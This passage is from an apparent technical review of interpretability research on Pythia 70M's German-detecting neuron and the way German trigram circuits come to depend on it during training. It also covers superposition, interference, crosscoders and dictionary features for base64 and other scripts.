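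With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In the shared scheme, the number of neurons grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors, if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a later review, gives slower growth, close to the square root of the number of features. Both results describe idealised networks with on/off features, so we can infer little from the growth rates about a layer of 2,048 GELU neurons. A model that only needs to gate its German n-grams also has an easier task, because it needs only the pairs that include German. But the scheme shows how a trigram can depend on German without any single neuron responding only to that trigram in German text.

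Gurnee and colleagues' pair detectors behave somewhat similarly. One of them fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so its activation alone does not show which phrase is present. Gurnee and colleagues associate such neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, a pattern that appears mostly in early layers, whereas the gated n-grams are in layers 4 and 5. These findings are compatible, because the threshold $c$ also depends on what the rest of the stream contributes, but one can't assume that the late neurons work like the early ones.

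*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some transformers have neurons that detect individual n-grams. A search in Pythia 70M might therefore find a few neurons that respond almost only to one trigram, even if most trigrams are spread across many neurons.

Some of the later units might be attention heads, since the indirect route includes the 16 heads in layers 4 and 5. A head could use the German signal to attend more strongly to the previous token, or copy the signal from an earlier position. Replacing the outputs of the heads and the MLP layers separately would show how much each contributes.

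It may also be hard to identify which components pass information about " die" to " in". Svete and Cotterell prove that a transformer can reproduce the same n-gram model with $n-1$ heads in one layer, with one head in each of $n-1$ layers, or with a single head followed by a more complicated calculation. They conclude that the attention pattern of an individual head does not show whether a model has learned an n-gram model. Their proofs concern idealised forms of attention, not trained models, but a trained model may still implement the n-gram even if no head attends to the previous token.

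### How far the result extends

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked n-grams for which the German neuron matters, and that their results therefore do not describe German n-grams in general. Their 189 trigrams show that some completions depend strongly on the neuron, but not how common this is. Estimating that would require measuring the effect on a random sample of German trigrams that the model completes well.

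Choosing the trigrams with the largest effects also tends to exaggerate those effects. The measured rise in loss depends partly on the passage, so a trigram is more likely to be chosen if its passage happened to produce a large rise. New random prompts correct for some of this, but Quirke and colleagues also used those prompts to filter the trigrams, so results from the same prompts would still be somewhat too high.

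The trigrams are unlikely to account for most of the 10% rise in loss on ordinary German text, because each one contributes little to the total. If their normal loss were a fifth of the average for a German token, and ablation doubled it and changed nothing else, half of all German tokens would have to be completions like these to raise the average by 10%. The neuron's direct effect on German text is also large, so it must account for some of the rest. N-grams that the filter excluded because the model completes them less reliably could account for more.

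Circuits other than contextual n-grams may also use L3N669. For example, later layers might use it to predict a noun's gender or where a German sentence places its verb, and neither prediction has to depend on a fixed pair of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suggest testing this either by identifying every circuit that uses the neuron or by showing that its boost to common German tokens and its effect on n-grams fully explain its influence on the loss.

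## How the German circuit forms during training

Pythia's saved checkpoints let researchers run the same tests at many points in training. The model learned the German trigrams and the German neuron, L3N669, at about the same time, in the first 1% of training, but the trigrams hardly depended on the neuron until much later.

### The order of events

Quirke and colleagues date events by checkpoint number. The steps in this table assume that they count from zero.

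| Checkpoint | Training step | Share of training | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 512 | 0.4% | Loss on the trigrams drops, and many neurons begin to separate German from English |
| 13 | 3,000 | 2% | L3N669 has reached an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 7% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 14% | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97, but the trigrams still barely depend on it |
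| 100 | 90,000 | 63% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by more than 10% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 100% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on the trigrams by more than 100% |

Around step 512, after reading about 1.1 billion tokens, the model learned almost all of the trigrams together, and its loss on ordinary German and English text also fell steeply. The trigram loss improved only slightly over the rest of training.

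The neighbouring checkpoints are steps 256 and 1,000, so "together" means within a window of several hundred steps. The model could have learned the trigrams a hundred steps before or after the German neurons, and the checkpoints would not show it. The Hugging Face user teys7007 found the released checkpoints too coarse for a different early event and retrained a larger Pythia model to save more of them (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). Doing the same for Pythia 70M would take less compute.

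L3N669 kept improving after the trigram loss had levelled off. Its F1 rose from 0.9 to 0.97, so the share of tokens it misclassified fell from about 10% to about 3%, assuming its errors were evenly split between the two languages.

Yet at step 10,000, ablating this fairly accurate detector raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. If the loss was 3.0 (an invented figure), it rose by 0.012, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. This small effect seems to conflict with the view of Quirke and colleagues that the neuron had an independent function early on, partly by boosting common German tokens. Its output vector does favour those tokens, but at this stage the boost did little to improve the model's predictions. Other German neurons may also have compensated for the ablation.

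### How dependence can grow while predictions stay the same

The trigrams came to depend on L3N669 without the model predicting them much better. The gating formula $z = \alpha n + \beta a + c$ shows how this can happen. Suppose a later neuron starts out firing on " die in" in any language, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0$ and $c = -1$. Training then raises $\beta a$, the German neuron's contribution, and lowers the threshold term $c$ by the same amount. As in the earlier example, each unit of the later neuron's output adds 3 to the logit of " der", the one competing token has a logit of 0, and pinning L3N669 sets its activation to 0.

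| $\beta a$ in German | $c$ | Output, normal | Output, L3N669 pinned | Loss, normal | Loss, L3N669 pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | −1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The normal loss in German is the same in every row, while the loss after ablation rises about fourteenfold. In the second row, ablation already roughly doubles the loss, about the same effect as in the trained model. Training could pass through these rows in small steps, but the pressure to lower the loss on German trigrams would not cause it to, because the model predicts them equally well in every row.

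The effect of an ablation could also grow because L3N669 fires more strongly on German, even if the later neurons' weights don't change. Computing $\beta$ at each checkpoint, which requires no text, would distinguish the two explanations.

The choice of trigrams probably exaggerates the growth, because Quirke and colleagues picked ones that depend on L3N669, presumably in the fully trained model. Even if each trigram's dependence drifted at random during training, those with a high value at the end would on average show a rise towards the end. The figures for ordinary German text don't have this problem and also rise, from 0.4% to more than 10%, so the growth is probably real, though its size on the trigrams is less certain.

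### Second-order circuits

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit made from components that the model has already learned separately. Here, these are the German detection circuit, which ends in L3N669, and the neurons that complete German n-grams. In an earlier abstract, Quirke and colleagues used the term "hierarchical feature" and said that the German neuron also formed gradually. In the later paper, they say that L3N669 mostly formed in the early jump. Both descriptions fit the data, since the neuron's F1 reached 0.9 within 3,000 steps and then took another 17,000 to reach 0.97.

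Other circuits also build on earlier components. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head that passes each position the identity of the previous token. In the small transformers studied in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), these previous-token heads develop in the stage before the induction heads. Induction heads improve predictions on repeated text, but the German circuit is unusual because its parts joined without a corresponding drop in the loss.

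Quirke and colleagues also describe second-order circuits as forming gradually. Gradual formation makes more sense as a finding about this circuit than as part of the definition, because a model could in principle connect two existing circuits suddenly.

### German neurons that do not last

In total, 229 neurons, including L3N669, reached an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. They make up nearly 2% of the model's neurons. On a balanced test, a probe that labels every token German scores 0.67, so 0.85 is well above the baseline but far from a clean separation of German from other text.

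Most of these neurons formed around checkpoint 10 and were German neurons only briefly. Their typical F1 dropped steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15 (steps 512 to 5,000). Few of them had any noticeable effect when ablated, but Quirke and colleagues plotted the ablations only at every tenth checkpoint. Checkpoint 20 is step 10,000, so a neuron that was useful only between steps 1,000 and 5,000 could have gone unnoticed.

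These short-lived German neurons resemble class-selective neurons in image classifiers, which fire mainly on pictures of one output class, such as a particular animal. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that class-selective neurons form early in training and later disappear. The damage from ablating one also grows early and then fades. The German neurons appear and disappear in the same way, but no one has seen a similar peak in their importance. Unlike class-selective neurons, they respond to a property of the input that is not one of the model's possible outputs.

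Quirke and colleagues don't know why the model forms so many German neurons and then loses them. The neurons may never have specialised in German. Early in training, the residual stream may contain little besides a few strong signals, one of which distinguishes German from English, and many neurons would then respond to it by chance. Suppose German text shifts a neuron's input by 2, and everything else in the stream makes that input vary with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between the two averages gives an F1 of about 0.84. If the model then learns more features and the standard deviation doubles, the F1 falls to about 0.69, even though German text still shifts the input by 2. One could test this by measuring whether the neurons' average activations on German and English move closer together or only become noisier.

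A few of the early neurons did last, and became gradually more important. The checkpoints do not show why L3N669 was among them.

### Did the parts join in many small jumps?

According to the quantization model of neural scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model's abilities consist of discrete pieces, and it learns each piece abruptly. An ability that seems to improve smoothly does so because it combines many pieces that the model learned at different times.

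The slow growth of the trigrams' dependence on L3N669 may not be a counterexample, because an average over many trigrams can hide jumps. Suppose each of the 189 trigrams came to depend on L3N669 suddenly, at a random time between step 20,000 and the end of training. Only one or two trigrams would switch between one checkpoint and the next, so the average would rise almost smoothly. Quirke and colleagues' plots summarise all the trigrams together, so they cannot rule this out. Separate curves for individual trigrams would be more informative, though even one of these could look gradual if the trigram depends on several later neurons that connected at different times.

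*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) describes POLCA, a 2025 method by Kangaslahti and colleagues that looks for hidden jumps of this sort in the loss on groups of similar examples. The ordinary loss on the trigrams is nearly flat after the early jump, so the same kind of analysis would have to use the loss after ablation.

The flat loss is a separate difficulty for the quantization model, which describes abilities that improve prediction. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that only rearrange what the language model already does may form differently from those that lower the loss directly. They do not claim to have refuted the quantization model.

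Whether a change looks like a jump also depends on the time scale. The trigram loss fell within about a thousand steps, while the effect of ablating L3N669 took 80,000 steps to grow from 0.4% to more than 10%. But the step number increased only ninefold over that period. In Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found that accuracy on a test of English grammar climbed from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, about a thirtyfold increase, and they call this a phase transition. On a logarithmic time scale, which researchers often use, the supposedly gradual joining of the German circuit is at least as steep.

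### The learning-rate warm-up

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Pythia's learning rate starts near zero and rises linearly during a standard warm-up. In the published settings, warm-up lasts for the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps, so the early jump at about step 512 happens during warm-up. Quirke and colleagues point out that warm-up might be partly responsible for the jump. If the weights barely change at first, many abilities that would otherwise have appeared at different times could appear together once the learning rate is higher.

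Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained variants of Pythia 14M and 70M with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times as long as the original. They measured how well the models predicted artificial text with the same n-gram statistics as the Pile, but did not test German neurons or German trigrams. They made the artificial text by counting how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs in the Pile and sampling new sequences from those frequencies. For runs of three and four tokens, they used a subset of the Pile.

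With the normal warm-up, the loss on artificial text that matches only single-token frequencies reaches its minimum first, followed by the loss on text that matches token-pair frequencies, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rise until about step 1,000, as the model starts to predict structure that these texts lack, and fall again later when it learns to pick up the pattern from the text itself. The order is the same across the ten training runs of Pythia 70M with different random seeds. The German trigrams appear around step 512, while the model is moving beyond token-pair statistics, which is when one would expect it to learn sequences of three.

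Lengthening the warm-up did not consistently change the overall shape of these curves. This is evidence that the order in which the model learns n-gram statistics doesn't depend on the normal warm-up. Belrose and colleagues also found that image classifiers, including one trained without warm-up, learn simple statistics before complex ones.

But a curve can keep its shape and still move in time. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, takes steps whose size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the total distance that the weights can travel by step $t$ is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates up to then. During a linear warm-up of $W$ steps, this sum is

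$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{s}{W}\,\eta_{\max} \approx \frac{t^2}{2W}\,\eta_{\max}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate. Making $W$ ten times larger means that $t$ must be $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times larger to give the same sum. If distance were all that mattered, an event at step 512 would move to about step 1,600. On a logarithmic scale, the curve would shift but look the same.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the warm-up determined when the jump happened, or whether it caused the German neurons and trigrams to appear together. The long warm-up variant of Pythia 70M would be a good model to test. A researcher would have to find its German neuron, which might be in a different place, and then measure when the neuron and the trigrams appeared. If they appeared at clearly different times, the normal warm-up probably explains why they appeared together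 in the original model. The warm-up is less likely to explain the late growth in dependence, because that happened long after the learning rate peaked.

### Following features across checkpoints

Quirke and colleagues followed single neurons, so they could miss a feature that moved from one set of neurons to another. More recent work follows features with a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that reads activations from several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For a given token, let $a^\theta$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $\theta$. The crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths from all the checkpoints together and uses them to rebuild the activations at each one:

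$$f_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_e^\theta a^\theta + b_e\Big)_i, \qquad \hat a^\theta = b_d^\theta + \sum_i f_i \, d_i^\theta$$

Feature $i$ therefore has the same strength $f_i$ at every checkpoint, but its direction $d_i^\theta$ can change. At checkpoints where the feature does not exist yet, the sparsity penalty pushes the length of $d_i^\theta$ towards zero. Ge and colleagues plot this length over training to see when a feature emerges. They checked this measure by training ordinary probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint, and the probes' errors were smaller where the length was greater, with an average correlation of −0.87.

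Most features not present at random initialisation began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most induction and wider-context features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features emerged suddenly and others gradually.

The dates for context features are close to when Pythia 70M came to depend on L3N669, but much later than when L3N669 could already detect German. The two measures differ, because a neuron can separate two languages well while contributing little to the activations as a whole. The models also differ in size by a factor of about a hundred. So the dates may match by coincidence.

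Ge and colleagues also found that most features in Pythia-160M changed direction sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. This might explain the short-lived German neurons. If the direction that represents German turned in the same way in Pythia 70M, neurons aligned with the old direction would stop separating the languages, while the model could still represent German just as well. Most emergent features in the crosscoder lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, which suggests that features are more durable than the neurons that respond to them. However, step 1,000 is within the warm-up, and Ge and colleagues studied only Pythia models, so this turning point has the same possible confound as the German jump.

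A crosscoder feature shows when a direction appears, but not when later layers begin to use it. Bayazit and colleagues come closer to measuring use. They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time and estimated each feature's indirect effect at each checkpoint, meaning how much ablating it would hurt the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. The relative indirect effect of a feature at checkpoint $c$ is its share of the total:

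$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

In Pythia-1B, for example, one feature that detects prepositions scores 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.99 at 286 billion. Grammar accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, yet features like this one became important later. The German circuit also became more important while the trigram loss was flat. The parallel is incomplete because a feature that matters only at the end may also have appeared only at the end. The counterpart of L3N669 would be a feature that is present early but important only late. One could look for such a feature by comparing the length of its direction with its relative indirect effect. Bayazit and colleagues group their published examples by importance, which does not single out these cases.

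The German trigrams became more dependent on language as training went on. In BLOOM-1B, a model trained on many languages, Bayazit and colleagues found that features often respond to one language early in training, while later ones tend to be shared, especially among languages that use the Latin alphabet. At 6 billion tokens, for example, one feature for the main verb of a sentence responded only to English. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) follows neurons in a smaller BLOOM model from step 1,000 to step 400,000 to test whether separate encodings of "house", "casa" and "Haus" merge into one concept. Greater sharing is compatible with the German result, because a model can share the concept of a house between languages and still need information about which language it is writing to choose the word.

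None of these studies traces a connection forming between two existing features. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for particular concepts emerge at clear thresholds in training time, but this too concerns when features appear, not when later parts of the model begin to use them.

### Attention heads that connect late

The closest parallel to the German circuit comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied multigrams in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Multigrams are common token sequences that may have gaps between the tokens. At first, heads in both layers separately memorised simple multigrams. Later, some first-layer heads began to forget theirs and instead pass information to second-layer heads, which learned more complicated sequences such as nested brackets.

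To find when this change happened, Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to one second-layer head that matches brackets. The ablation began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they expected the heads to connect. The heads' weights changed at the same time, so that the second-layer heads read more strongly from the first-layer heads' output.

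Wang and colleagues also found an attention head that became partly specialised in code. They used the local learning coefficient, which estimates how precisely a head's weights need to be set by randomly nudging them near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. Two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code from GitHub. Ablating that head did the most damage on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. This doesn't make it a context unit like L3N669, because it may have learned the kinds of repetition common in code without ever representing whether a text is code.

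As in Pythia, the model first learned the parts of the multigram circuit separately and connected them later. But the first-layer heads lost some of their earlier functions, whereas L3N669 kept detecting German and got better at it. The second-layer head also needed the connection to match nested brackets, while Pythia could already complete the German trigrams before its connection formed.

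## Why a model would make n-grams depend on context

Training tied the German trigrams to L3N669 without a matching drop in the loss on those trigrams, so any benefit must lie elsewhere. Quirke and colleagues call the purpose of the circuit a mystery. They offer a conjecture, which they say is not a primary focus of their paper: the dependence might reduce interference between n-grams in superposition. Spelled out, the argument is:

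1. There are far more useful n-grams than neurons.
2. The model therefore stores n-grams in superposition, and each neuron serves many of them.
3. Because n-grams share neurons, unrelated text can partly activate the units for a German n-gram and make wrong tokens more likely.
4. If those units also need a signal that the text is German, they stay off in other text.
5. Fewer false activations mean a lower loss, so training favours the dependence.

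The shortage of neurons is plausible in a model as small as Pythia 70M. Gurnee and colleagues argue that much larger models have it too, because GPT-3 has probably learned the names of more people than it has neurons (roughly five million), and nearly every full name is an n-gram of at least two tokens.

The shortage may ease as models grow. *Neurons in Large Language Models* counts how many n-grams account for at least 95% of each neuron's activations in the lower half of a model, and the count is smaller in larger models. If the German gate is useful because of interference, n-grams should depend less on context neurons in larger models. Consistent with this, ablating one context neuron does far less damage in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the smallest one, but that could also be because the larger model has several neurons for the same context.

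### How word pairs share neurons

The best evidence that n-grams share neurons comes from Gurnee and colleagues' study of compound words. They started with the thousand most common word pairs in the Pile's test set and kept those in which neither word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From these they picked 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". For each pair they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it and 8,000 ending in a pair that shared only one of its words.

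The neurons that pass this test also fire on unrelated phrases, yet the sum of three of them picks out "social security" almost perfectly. A table with invented activations shows how:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| credit card | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Every neuron fires more strongly on some other phrase than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron would single out that phrase. But a later unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{sum} - 5)$ outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for the other three.

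This works because only one of the phrases can end at a given token. If "credit card" and "blood pressure" could both be present at once, the sum would be 8 and the later unit would fire by mistake. Gurnee and colleagues call this simultaneous interference. They use the term alternating interference for confusing one feature with another that is present alone. If two independent features each occur with probability $p$, both occur together with probability $p^2$, so rare features seldom interfere simultaneously. Different n-grams of the same length never end at the same token, so only alternating interference remains, and a threshold can deal with that.

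This also weakens the conjecture. Gurnee and colleagues expect n-gram detectors to leave a clear gap between true and false activations, so that later layers can use them with few false positives. If a threshold already works that well, a German gate has little interference left to suppress. The conjecture therefore needs interference that the threshold doesn't remove. One possible source is other information in the residual stream at the same position, such as topic and grammar. In their work on toy networks, Elhage and colleagues point out that interference adds up when more features are active at once than the arrangement can handle.

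### Large input weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Suppose a model stores $n$ on/off features, only one of which can be on at a time, as $n$ points evenly spaced around a circle of radius $r$. One ReLU unit per feature then tries to recover it. Each unit's input vector is its own feature's point, so it has length $r$. When a feature is on, its unit receives $r^2$ and the units for the two neighbouring points receive $r^2\cos(2\pi/n)$. For the right unit to output exactly 1 and all others 0, we need

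$$r^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -r^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

| Features on the circle | Length of input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Packing in more features requires larger input weights and more negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of the input weights by the bias for every neuron in seven Pythia models. The products were strikingly more negative in the early layers, as this construction suggests.

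They treat this as only suggestive evidence. The construction has as many units as features, so it describes crowding in the residual stream, not features sharing neurons, and they acknowledge that something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

A later paper gives a reason to take that caveat seriously. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starts and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. These neurons typically had large weights and strongly negative biases compared with the rest of their layer, but their activation patterns were what one would expect from neurons that respond to a single feature. Large weights and a strongly negative bias may therefore show only that a neuron needs a strong match before it fires, regardless of how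 many features it responds to.

### False activations with and without a German gate

A small calculation shows what a gate could achieve. Take a later neuron with pre-activation $z = \alpha n + \beta a + c$, as in the earlier gating example, and add random interference from other features with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Without a gate, let $\alpha = 2$, $\beta a = 0$ and $c = -1$. With a gate, let $\beta a = 1$ in German and 0 in English, and lower $c$ to −2. If the interference follows a normal distribution, the chances that the neuron fires are:

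| Text | $z$, no gate | Fires, no gate | $z$, gate | Fires, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, n-gram present | 1 | 99.4% | 1 | 99.4% |
| German, n-gram absent | −1 | 0.6% | −1 | 0.6% |
| English, n-gram absent | −1 | 0.6% | −2 | 0.00003% |

If the model had 1,000 such units, about six would fire by mistake on a typical English token without the gate, and almost none with it. The gate would not change how often they fire by mistake in German.

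The effect on the loss could still be tiny. When one of these units fires by mistake, its average output is about 0.13. If each unit of output adds 3 to the logit of a German token, that token's odds rise by nearly half. If the token had a probability of one in a thousand in the English sentence, the loss on the correct token would rise by about 0.0005, and six such mistakes would raise it by about 0.003. If each German token had a probability of one in 100,000, the six together would add only about 0.00003. Other parts of the model already make German words unlikely in English text, so the gate prevents errors that barely raise the loss.

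The calculation ignores any harm that false activations in layer 4 do to units in layer 5, but it suggests that the pressure towards gating is weak. Weak pressure would fit the slow growth of the trigrams' dependence on L3N669, though that growth could be slow for other reasons.

### Where the benefit should appear

The flat trigram loss doesn't count much against the conjecture, because the gate in the calculation changes nothing in German, so the loss on German trigrams should stay the same. The benefit should appear on text without German n-grams, such as English, French and code. The loss on English did improve over training, but the model was learning many other things, so we can't tell from the loss curve how much of the improvement came from gating.

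An intervention could test whether the false activations matter. It would run the trained model on English text, give layers 4 and 5 the activation that L3N669 usually has in German, and leave the neuron's direct contribution to the logits at its English value. In the example, this moves $z$ from −2 back to −1 and restores the false activations. If they matter, the loss on English should rise. It should rise much less in the same test at step 20,000, before the trigrams depended on the neuron.

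Quirke and colleagues' indirect ablation is the opposite experiment. It measures how much worse the model predicts the trigrams without the context signal, but it can't show how much the gate improves predictions on other text.

A rise in the English loss would not be enough evidence by itself, because a false German signal might make the later layers predict German for reasons unrelated to n-grams. One would also need to check that the extra errors come from n-gram units firing where their n-gram is absent.

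### Other explanations

Alternatively, the German signal may let the model do the same job with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to explain grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data starts to generalise to new examples much later. The paper attributes this to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Weight decay strengthens circuits that produce large logits from small weights, and with enough data these tend to be the circuits that generalise.

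Weight decay could have a similar effect here. Suppose the n-gram signal has size 1, L3N669 has an activation of 2 in German, and the two signals lie in perpendicular directions of unit length. For the n-gram alone to give a total input of 2, $\alpha$ must be 2, so the squared length of the weights is 4. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the total in German is still 2, but the squared length is only 1.25. However, $z$ without the n-gram rises from −1 to 0 in German, so the neuron comes closer to firing on all German text. The loss on German therefore limits how far the weights can shrink this way.

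Measuring the weights at each checkpoint would distinguish the two explanations. In both, $\beta$ grows. If the gate exists to suppress false activations, the threshold term $c$ should fall while $\alpha$ stays about the same. If it exists to reduce total weight, $\alpha$ should fall and $c$ need not change. Retraining without weight decay would be a less clear test, because the dependence might weaken under either explanation. The weights could grow larger, and larger weights with a more negative bias also reduce false activations.

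Another possibility is that gating lets the model reuse neurons across contexts. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Because the two kinds of text don't mix, later layers can use the context to tell which feature is meant. Similarly, a neuron that helps to complete a German trigram could also help to complete an English phrase. Quirke and colleagues also describe the circuit as "internal memory management", which fits reuse at least as well as noise suppression. But they say that the circuit may reduce superposition, and reuse would increase it, since each neuron would represent more features.

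To distinguish reuse from noise suppression, one could list the English phrases that activate the later neurons at step 20,000 and at the end of training. Noise suppression should make the neurons activate less on English, whereas reuse should make them activate on new English phrases and give them output weights that help predict what follows those phrases.

The dependence could also be a by-product with no benefit of its own. L3N669 directly boosts common German tokens, which lowers the loss on German, so training would tend to strengthen its output. Some later neurons will have input vectors that happen to overlap with its output vector, so their inputs on German text will shift more as that output grows. Training would then adjust their other weights to keep the German predictions accurate, and those predictions would come to depend on L3N669.

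In this case the overlap should stay near chance. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.04. One could test this by computing the cosine between L3N669's output vector and the input vector of every neuron in layers 4 and 5 at each checkpoint. If the by-product explanation is right, the cosines should remain small, some positive and some negative, while L3N669's output gets larger. If the gate is useful, the input vectors of the neurons that complete German n-grams should become clearly aligned with L3N669's output vector. The published trigrams can't show which explanation is right, because the selection would have discarded any that improve without the neuron.

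### Later work on interference

No one seems to have published a test of the conjecture on the German circuit. The closest later work studies interference in other models.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines connections that exist only because features overlap, and that don't reduce the loss and may increase it. One of its toy models has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occur together, much like words from two languages. The connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. These negative connections are harmless because a feature from the other set should be off anyway, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Overlapping features can therefore suppress each other without a separate context unit. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary, and their network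 is too simple to build a gate like the German one.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for the same effect in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It rewrites the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, and measures how the loss changes when a connection is removed. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful, but its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model counteract it.

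Some of the interference crosses languages. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest output weights favour tokens in Arabic script. These connections also have little effect. This suggests that interference between languages may do little harm even in a model with no known language gate.

The same measurement could test the German circuit, with one change. Besides removing the connection from L3N669 to a later neuron, one would have to raise the later neuron's threshold term $c$ by the amount that the connection adds in German, so that the neuron works as it would without a gate. Removing the connection alone would do almost nothing in English, where L3N669 is nearly off. After both steps, any rise in the loss on English would measure how much the gate helps there.

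## Dictionary features for base64, Arabic, Hebrew and DNA

Some neurons respond to kinds of text other than German. About a year before the work on Pythia, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that a neuron in a one-layer transformer built at Anthropic seemed to fire precisely on base64. Bricken and colleagues found no such neuron in a different one-layer transformer from the same company, but their sparse autoencoder recovered base64 as a direction across many neurons, along with features for Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. They tested these four features more thoroughly than anyone has tested most context neurons.

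### The base64 neuron

Elhage and colleagues were trying to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the nonlinearity in the MLP layers. GELU and ReLU act on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature gives them the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron outputs about 3.8 and the others output 0. If the feature instead gives them (2, 2, 2, 2), each neuron outputs only 0.5. The two input vectors have the same length, but the spread-out one shrinks to a quarter of its size, which creates pressure during training to line features up with single neurons.

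In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of rose from about 35% to about 60%. One of these neurons was active on base64. Elhage and colleagues computed its effect on each token's logit and found that it raised the logits of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and lowered those of English words. When the current text is base64, the neuron therefore makes further base64 more likely.

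They judged what a neuron responds to from about twenty texts that activated it strongly. They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this method, which ignores weak activations.

Weak activations are a particular problem in SoLU models. With SoLU alone, these models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by rescaling the layer's output to a standard size, but this also enlarges the spread-out features that SoLU had shrunk. They sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" and found that, after the rescaling, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. They did not publish the same check for the base64 neuron, so it may have other functions when weakly active.

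### A score for "this text is Arabic"

Bricken and colleagues used an ordinary ReLU layer of 512 neurons and looked for features with a sparse autoencoder. They wanted to examine weak activations as well as strong ones, over millions of tokens, which requires a definition of each context that a computer can apply. They chose contexts with a known set of characters and scored each string of text $s$ by how much more likely it is in that context than in the training data as a whole:

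$$\text{score}(s) = \ln \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

They call this score a proxy. They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. For base64, they treated every character as a random draw from the 64 that the encoding uses, and gave any other character a probability of $10^{-10}$. For DNA, they gave each of the letters A, C, G and T a probability of one quarter.

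Suppose one in 500,000 training tokens is "zf" (an invented frequency). Its probability in base64 is $1/64^2$, or 1 in 4,096, so its score is $\ln(500{,}000/4{,}096) \approx 4.8$. The token "the", without a space before it, is also valid base64. But if one in 1,000 training tokens is "the", its score is $\ln(1{,}000/64^3) \approx -5.6$, because it is far more common in ordinary text than in a random base64 string.

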